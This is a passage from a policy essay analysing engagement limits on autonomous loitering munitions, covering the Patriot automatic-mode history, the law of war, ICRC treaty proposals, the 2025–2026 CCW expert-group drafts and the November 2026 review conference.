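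Predictable mistakes and small exposure together limit harm more than either does alone. In the 100-munition calculation, halving the number of look-alikes has the same effect as halving the false acceptance rate, and a commander can often achieve it by choosing a quieter hour or a smaller area. Engineers can also verify the area and time checks, unlike a tired operator's judgement. Work cites an analysis which found that misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces were responsible for in the war in Afghanistan. In most of those cases a person had made the error.

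Work also warns against demanding human approval for every step. One American bomb releases 40 submunitions that find and attack vehicles within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. He thinks that if a rule required this, commanders might turn to unguided weapons that do more damage around the target. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study by the research organisation CNA, similarly rates the risk from the most common fears as low, because armed forces use such weapons as part of a larger process with other safeguards.

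But people can predict a mistake only if they have thought of the object that might be confused with a target. It is easy to look for bulldozers, but the people who programmed the Patriot's criteria had apparently not foreseen that a returning friendly fighter could meet them. The larger process did not save the Tornado either, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and a poor picture of the air traffic around them.

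Work's own examples support his argument less than he suggests. He writes that weapons with autonomous functions have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades, but most of those weapons attacked targets that a person had selected. Among those that searched an area for targets, the Tomahawk anti-ship missile was never used in combat. LOCAAS could fly 70 miles and then search about 160 square kilometres for mobile missile launchers, ten times the area of the box in the running example. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because Pentagon leaders feared unintended engagements, especially in larger or longer searches. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

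Work argues that the cancellation of LOCAAS proves the department gives up weapons it can't trust. He has a fair point, and the cancellation is probably the best evidence against the charge that armies always widen the limits on their weapons. But LOCAAS had a target library, a bounded area and a limited search time, and its sponsors decided that these limits were not enough over land.

### The case that limits reassure falsely

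Opponents of these weapons think that drawing the permitted attack area as a box on a screen makes an attack seem more controlled than it is. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objects that an operator who sets some parameters still doesn't choose the individual target.

A stronger version of this objection is that limits become permission to attack anything within them. Before launch, the staff decides whether the area is acceptable. Once the staff approves it, the munition may attack anything there that matches the target description, and nobody considers each target individually, such as a radar beside a clinic. The commander may feel that they have approved a target when they have approved only a place and a description. SIPRI (2023) reports a related dispute among lawyers over whether a whole class of targets can count as one "specific military objective".

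*Crimes of Dispassion* takes the objection further, arguing that autonomous weapons make killing systematic by turning the commander, the operator and the target into parts of a technical process. It argues that this encourages the people involved to value their targets' lives less and weakens their sense of moral responsibility. If that is right, better limits could make matters worse, because people have little reason to stop and think about a process that rarely goes wrong. The claim is about attitudes, so counting wrong attacks cannot confirm or refute it. Mines and long-range artillery already put a similar distance between the user and the victim.

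Defenders can answer that the limits don't authorize any strike, since each one within them must still be lawful, as the ICRC insists. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that the law judges people by the information reasonably available to them. A pilot or an artillery crew doesn't have to notice everything a soldier in the trench would see.

This answer is sound if the staff examines the whole box. It is weaker if the staff treats drawing the box as a substitute for examining it, which is most tempting when time is short. The Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of the law of war, argues that people must limit every attack in space and time so that they can recognise changing circumstances and adjust soon enough. By that standard, a limit is useful only if somebody is still paying attention when it expires.

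The other main worry is that armies will loosen the limits once they have the weapon. A roboticist who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control predicts in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that major militaries will gradually widen their use of any new kind of weapon they acquire.

Patriot's history supports this prediction. Hawley, who worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s, says that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a missile defence meant for nuclear war. The designers included it partly because it was available. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use that mode because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. In 1991, Scud attacks left too little time for people to control each step, so crews switched it on. There were reports of near misses with friendly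 aircraft, but no shootdowns. The Army concluded that the automatic mode worked and kept relying on it, while reducing crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in 1992, without effect.

The Army had a good reason to use the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but after a single success against that kind of target, it relaxed a limit that had covered all targets. The limit existed only in guidance, and every battery already had the capability it restricted. LOCAAS never reached that point because officials stopped it before any unit had one. Limits can also be tightened again. In 2017 Hawley reported that the Air Force still kept the authority over Patriot launches that it had taken back in 2003, only after three deaths.

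Wider limits can do harm even when nothing appears to fail. If the commander of the 100 munitions doubles the search to an hour, the expected number of wrong attacks inside the limits rises from two to four. Every check still works and every munition stops on time, so an inspector who looked only for broken limits would find none. The staff would notice the change only if they had to re-estimate the expected number of wrong attacks, and get the new figure approved, each time they asked for a longer window or a larger box.

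## What the law of war and the treaty talks ask for

No treaty sets a maximum search area or search time for a loitering munition. The law of war has general rules on attacks, and governments disagree over whether those rules already contain the necessary limits or a new treaty should spell them out. They have discussed this in Geneva for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years.

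### Three rules about attacks

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to check their targets and reduce civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

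The fullest version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but much of its content binds them as customary law.

All three rules require somebody to judge a particular attack. The proportionality of destroying a radar depends on what the radar is doing that day and who is near it. The ICRC stresses that these duties fall on people, and that the protocol addresses some of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can compare a signal with a stored description, but a person has to decide whether that comparison is good enough for the place and time of the attack.

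The law also bans outright any weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC would include autonomous weapons whose behaviour their users cannot understand or predict, and compares using one to firing blind. It thinks a weapon that keeps learning after activation probably falls under this ban. A munition that hunts radars using a fixed signal library probably doesn't, but a commander who sent it to search a whole province could still be carrying out an indiscriminate attack. Engagement limits help determine whether a particular use of a lawful weapon is lawful.

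### From the rules to the limits

The ICRC's argument for limits starts from activation, the last moment when a person can apply the three rules. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that began at activation. A commander who launches twenty munitions therefore begins up to twenty attacks and has to be satisfied beforehand that each would be lawful wherever and whenever it happened.

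The limit on target types follows from the rule of distinction, because a commander can rely on a target still being lawful at impact only if its legal status is unlikely to change before then.

The limit on duration follows largely from the duty to take precautions in attack. An attacker normally has to call off an attack when circumstances change, but nobody can call off a munition that is out of contact. So the commander has to either keep the search short enough that little can change or keep a working link to the munition.

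Area matters most for proportionality, because the commander has to estimate the civilian harm at every place where a target might be. The number of engagements matters because each strike changes the situation for the next one. For example, the first explosion may bring an ambulance that was not there when the staff studied the area before launch.

The step from "the mission is acceptable" to "every possible strike must be lawful" is the most open to dispute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a radar in the box has a 99 per cent chance of being in open fields, where a strike would harm no civilians, and a 1 per cent chance of being beside a clinic, where a strike would kill 20. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.2, which a commander might consider acceptable for a radar, but a strike beside the clinic would be excessive if judged alone. On the ICRC's reading, the commander has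 to exclude the ground around the clinic or not launch. A lawyer who counted the whole mission as one attack could reply that the rule concerns expected harm, which here is 0.2 deaths. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack.

In this example, the duty to take feasible precautions would require the commander to exclude the clinic on either reading, since doing so gives up only a 1 per cent chance of finding the radar. The choice of reading matters when the radar is as likely to be among houses as in a field, since excluding the houses would then give up half the chance of finding it.

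The March 2026 edition of the ICRC's paper opens with a summary that turns this argument into proposals for a treaty. The treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For all others it would limit:

- the types of target;
- the duration, scale and geographic scope of the operation;
- the situations of use, to places where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

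Users would also have to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, "or, where necessary", the weapons would have to self-destruct or self-neutralize. The summary does not define "where necessary", but the obvious case is a munition that its operator can no longer reach. The argument about foreseeing every strike also supports this requirement, because a commander who has to limit a weapon's effects cannot ignore a live charge that may lie in a field for years.

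The restriction to places without civilians goes further than the three rules. The law of war permits an attack that harms civilians if the harm is not excessive, but this restriction would rule out the radar hunter's box if it contained even one inhabited farmhouse. The ICRC's derivation shows fairly convincingly that a commander needs some limits on area, time and targets, but not how tight they must be. The ICRC proposes no maximum in hours or square kilometres.

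### The view that existing law is enough

Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons, according to the transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose what form that control takes. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in some cases.

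In 2023, the United States and allies including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons, with prohibitions and other measures based on existing law. Under this approach, a time window or a self-destruction mechanism is one way to comply, alongside warnings to civilians, monitoring, testing and training, and the user chooses what the situation requires. At the September meeting, the US delegate asked for more work on how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges between states about their practice.

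On the last day of the expert talks, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. India wants any framework to leave room for legitimate research and development.

Flexibility is reasonable, because a single maximum search time set by treaty would be too strict for empty sea or too loose for busy roads. But the flexible approach lets each government decide when a limit is necessary and whether its own limits are tight enough. Austria warned the September meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law. Most of these governments accept that people must keep some control, so the dispute is over whether other states may hold them to a common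 minimum.

### How the draft wording changed

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) holds the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and decides by consensus. In its 2023 report, the group said that states should limit target types, duration, area and scale "when necessary". The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, is much more specific.

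| Subject | 2023 report | Draft of 18 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When states should set limits | "When necessary" | Whenever they use such weapons |
| Types of target | Limit them | Limit them, and restrict use to "military objects" |
| Duration and area | Limit them | Limit them, and keep the operation within a "defined perimeter" |
| Number of engagements | Only as part of "scale" | Named separately |
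| Changes to mission parameters by the weapon itself | Not on the list | No significant change without human intervention |
| Stopping and disarming | Not on the list | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-disarming |

Both texts use "should" for these measures. The December draft also has a stronger rule, which prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A commander who set no limits on a radar-hunting munition would probably break that rule, but one who set loose limits might not.

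The "defined perimeter" has no maximum size, so a boundary around a province would meet the requirement. It limits where the weapon operates but not where its warhead takes effect. The draft's term "military objects" is also unclear, because the usual legal term is "military objectives". It could mean either only things that are military by nature or anything that is a lawful target at the time.

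The provision on mission parameters is meant to cover weapons that change their own limits, and the draft expressly includes changes made through real-time machine learning. The draft does not define "significantly" or distinguish changes that widen the limits from safer ones that narrow them, such as moving the boundary inwards after losing the satellite signal. It would be better to forbid only changes that widen the limits.

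The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised version on 5 June 2026 and put it into the draft final report on 7 July, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On 28 August the ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep all the elements in the draft report. It also asked them to add a ban on weapons that target people and a restriction to objectives that are military by nature. The ICRC evidently didn't think the draft already contained either, so the phrase "military objects" in the December wording had not settled either point.

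### What "and/or" permits

Under the December draft, a state should ensure that its autonomous weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. A state can therefore choose a radio command, an automatic mechanism or both.

In a hypothetical case, 100 munitions find no target. The radio link still works for 70 of them when the search ends, and the automatic mechanism succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

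| Means of disarming | Munitions still armed, on average |
|---|---|
| Radio command only | 30 |
| Automatic mechanism only | 5 |
| Both | 1.5 |

All three choices would comply. The last row assumes that the two means fail independently, which is fairly plausible because hills and jamming can block a radio signal but do not stop a timer.

The automatic mechanism leaves fewer armed munitions behind than the radio command does, but it can't protect the people on a bus that pulls up beside the target ten minutes into the search. An operator needs a link to the munition to do that. The two means protect different people, but the word "or" allows a state to leave out either one.

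The choice among mechanisms weakens the provision further. If a munition's motor and fuze run on the same battery, its maker might claim that it already self-deactivates and so complies without any added mechanism. Unlike the 1996 mine protocol, the draft sets no maximum failure rate or deadline. It also doesn't require two mechanisms, whereas the cluster munitions convention does for the weapons it exempts.

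Some flexibility makes sense because the provision covers very different weapons. A gun that defends a ship needs an off switch, and a self-destruct mechanism would add nothing, but a munition that will be out of contact for its whole search can't rely on being switched off. The draft could have required an automatic mechanism in any munition that may lose its link. The ICRC's "where necessary" comes closer to this, though somebody would still have to decide what is necessary.

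### The report of 4 September 2026

The group's last session began on 31 August and was due to end on 4 September. The disarmament office UNODA (2026) lists a revised draft report dated 3 September. On the final afternoon the chair stopped the clock and called delegations back for 7.30 pm. They adopted the report by consensus that day.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by an operator. Before the adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that this covers a system that decides for itself which objects within a class to attack, but that a particular formation the attackers have identified themselves is a different case. Directive 3000.09 makes much the same distinction. The radar hunter therefore counts as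 an autonomous weapon however narrow its target class is, and a government can't exclude it by arguing that the operator chose the type of radar.

The phrase "operating together" replaced the June draft's "functionally integrated". The chair thought the meaning had not changed. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new phrase is broader, because sensors and software in a network can operate together with a weapon without being built into it. The broader reading could usefully cover planning software that sets the limits for many munitions at once, but it might also cover equipment that nobody normally regards as part of a weapon.

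The report also requires control and human judgement, confirms that existing law applies, and includes measures on risk and accountability. It recommends that the treaty's review conference endorse these elements without prejudging later talks, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

Several governments regretted what the group had left out. At the September meeting, France listed four subjects that still needed work: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, the technical side of testing, and accountability in practice. The December draft had dealt with all four to some extent. The US delegate confirmed that the group had not agreed on when and how to review modified weapons. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human judgement and control.

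It is unclear what happened to the rule on mission parameters. On the final afternoon, Türkiye's delegate said that paragraph 36D did not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters that a person had authorised, so the text apparently still covered the subject then. Either delegates removed or weakened the rule that evening, or France did not regard what remained as a proper limit.

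Austria complained that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. International Business Times UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed the safeguards, including human review of targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch had earlier criticized US policy, but its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the report from the talks a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, even though it did not fully reflect the progress made.

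### The review conference in November

The review conference ended on Saturday 21 November without ordering the treaty negotiations that some governments had hoped for. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented agreement among the 128 member states. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol.

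The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it should bind them. This mandate goes further than the earlier one, which asked only for "elements of an instrument". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

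The outcome is closer to what the United States requested in September than to what Austria wanted. The US delegate had asked for a multi-year mandate, more meeting time and perhaps subgroups on legal and technical questions. Austria had argued that further deliberation without a clear aim would not settle the open issues. Panama had suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it had no mandate to negotiate.

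Support for negotiations seems to have been broad. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them members of the convention. Halfway through the conference, the campaign reported 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a looser test, so the increase may partly reflect a change in what the campaign counted.

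Under the consensus rule, any member can block the final text in 2028, so the drafters have a reason to keep "should" and "and/or". Governments have avoided this problem before by negotiating outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either ban. India, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty could set tighter limits, but it would probably not bind several of the countries that make and use the most loitering munitions.

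### Limits together with prohibitions

Campaigners accept the idea of limits. In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), the campaign group Article 36 found useful elements in an early draft and urged states to turn them into new law without delay. But Stop Killer Robots also wants prohibitions, especially on autonomous weapons that target people, and it criticised the November decision for delaying them.

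The case for combining bans with limits on area or time is that the limits control how much a weapon may do, but not whether anyone should use it at all. A treaty with only those limits would allow a munition to search for and attack people in a 4 by 4 km area for half an hour. A stricter treaty might reduce the area to 1 by 1 km, but the munition would still have to distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one who is not. If its sensors can't do that, a smaller area would reduce the number of mistakes but not prevent them.

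A ban on targeting people is also harder to weaken gradually than a limit on how long a munition may search, because a ban has no setting to adjust. With a time limit, a commander can ask for a longer search one operation at a time, and each request may look modest.

The ICRC cites two earlier bans in support of the two it proposes. States first restricted anti-personnel mines, and most later accepted a complete ban after the restrictions had failed to prevent great harm. States banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. The mine precedent is quite strong, because victims set off the mines themselves. The laser precedent is weaker, because few armies would have missed blinding lasers, whereas the war in Ukraine has given armies a pressing reason to want munitions that work without a radio link.

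Opponents of a ban can answer that it would also stop uses that better technology might one day make safer than an artillery barrage. Russia makes a related claim, that autonomy can reduce harm. But a munition that can't recognise surrender would have to become far more accurate before this was a strong argument for letting it attack people.

### Checking limits that exist in software

Even when a limit is well drafted, it is hard for one government to know whether another observes it. Inspectors can count missiles, measure their launchers and check some of a munition's built-in limits. If the radar hunter's battery lasts 40 minutes and the munition flies at 40 metres per second, it can't travel more than about 96 km in still air, which confines it to a circle of about 29,000 square kilometres. But an inspector couldn't tell from the battery or the airframe that the owner intends to confine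 it to a box of 16 square kilometres.

The box doesn't exist until a crew sets it, so it can't be inspected in peacetime. An inspector could at most check whether the software keeps attacks inside a box once it has one. The owner could demonstrate this by placing a suitable target just outside the boundary and flying the munition past it. This would be evidence only about that copy of the munition and that version of its software, which the owner could replace the next day without changing the munition's appearance.

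Reading the code would reveal more, but governments have strong reasons to refuse access. A target library shows which enemy signals a government has recorded, and the code may show an enemy how to avoid or mislead the munition. Türkiye said on the last day of the expert talks that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial restrictions.

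Records made at launch may be more promising than inspections. Arms-control researchers have proposed such schemes for more than a decade. Before launch, an army computes a short digital fingerprint of the mission file, which contains the geographic box, time window and target class, and deposits the fingerprint with a third party. The file itself stays secret. If somebody later accuses the army of an unlawful attack, it can show the file to investigators, who compute the fingerprint again. A match proves that the file has not changed since the army deposited the fingerprint.

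Under this scheme, an army could deposit fingerprints of several files and later reveal the most convenient one, so each munition would need a single deposit under its serial number. Even then, a match wouldn't prove that the munition had loaded that file or obeyed it. The munition's own log could help show that, but the log is usually destroyed when the warhead explodes.

The lack of inspection is less damaging than it would be in a nuclear weapons treaty, where one hidden violation could be decisive. Most of the law of war has no inspectors, and compliance depends on training, discipline and investigation afterwards. Nobody checks a gunner's estimate of civilian harm before the gun fires, for example. A duty to keep mission files would fit that practice fairly well, but the December draft only partly provided for one. It required each state to have internal mechanisms for investigating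 and reporting incidents that might have broken the law, so the state that launched the munition would keep the file.
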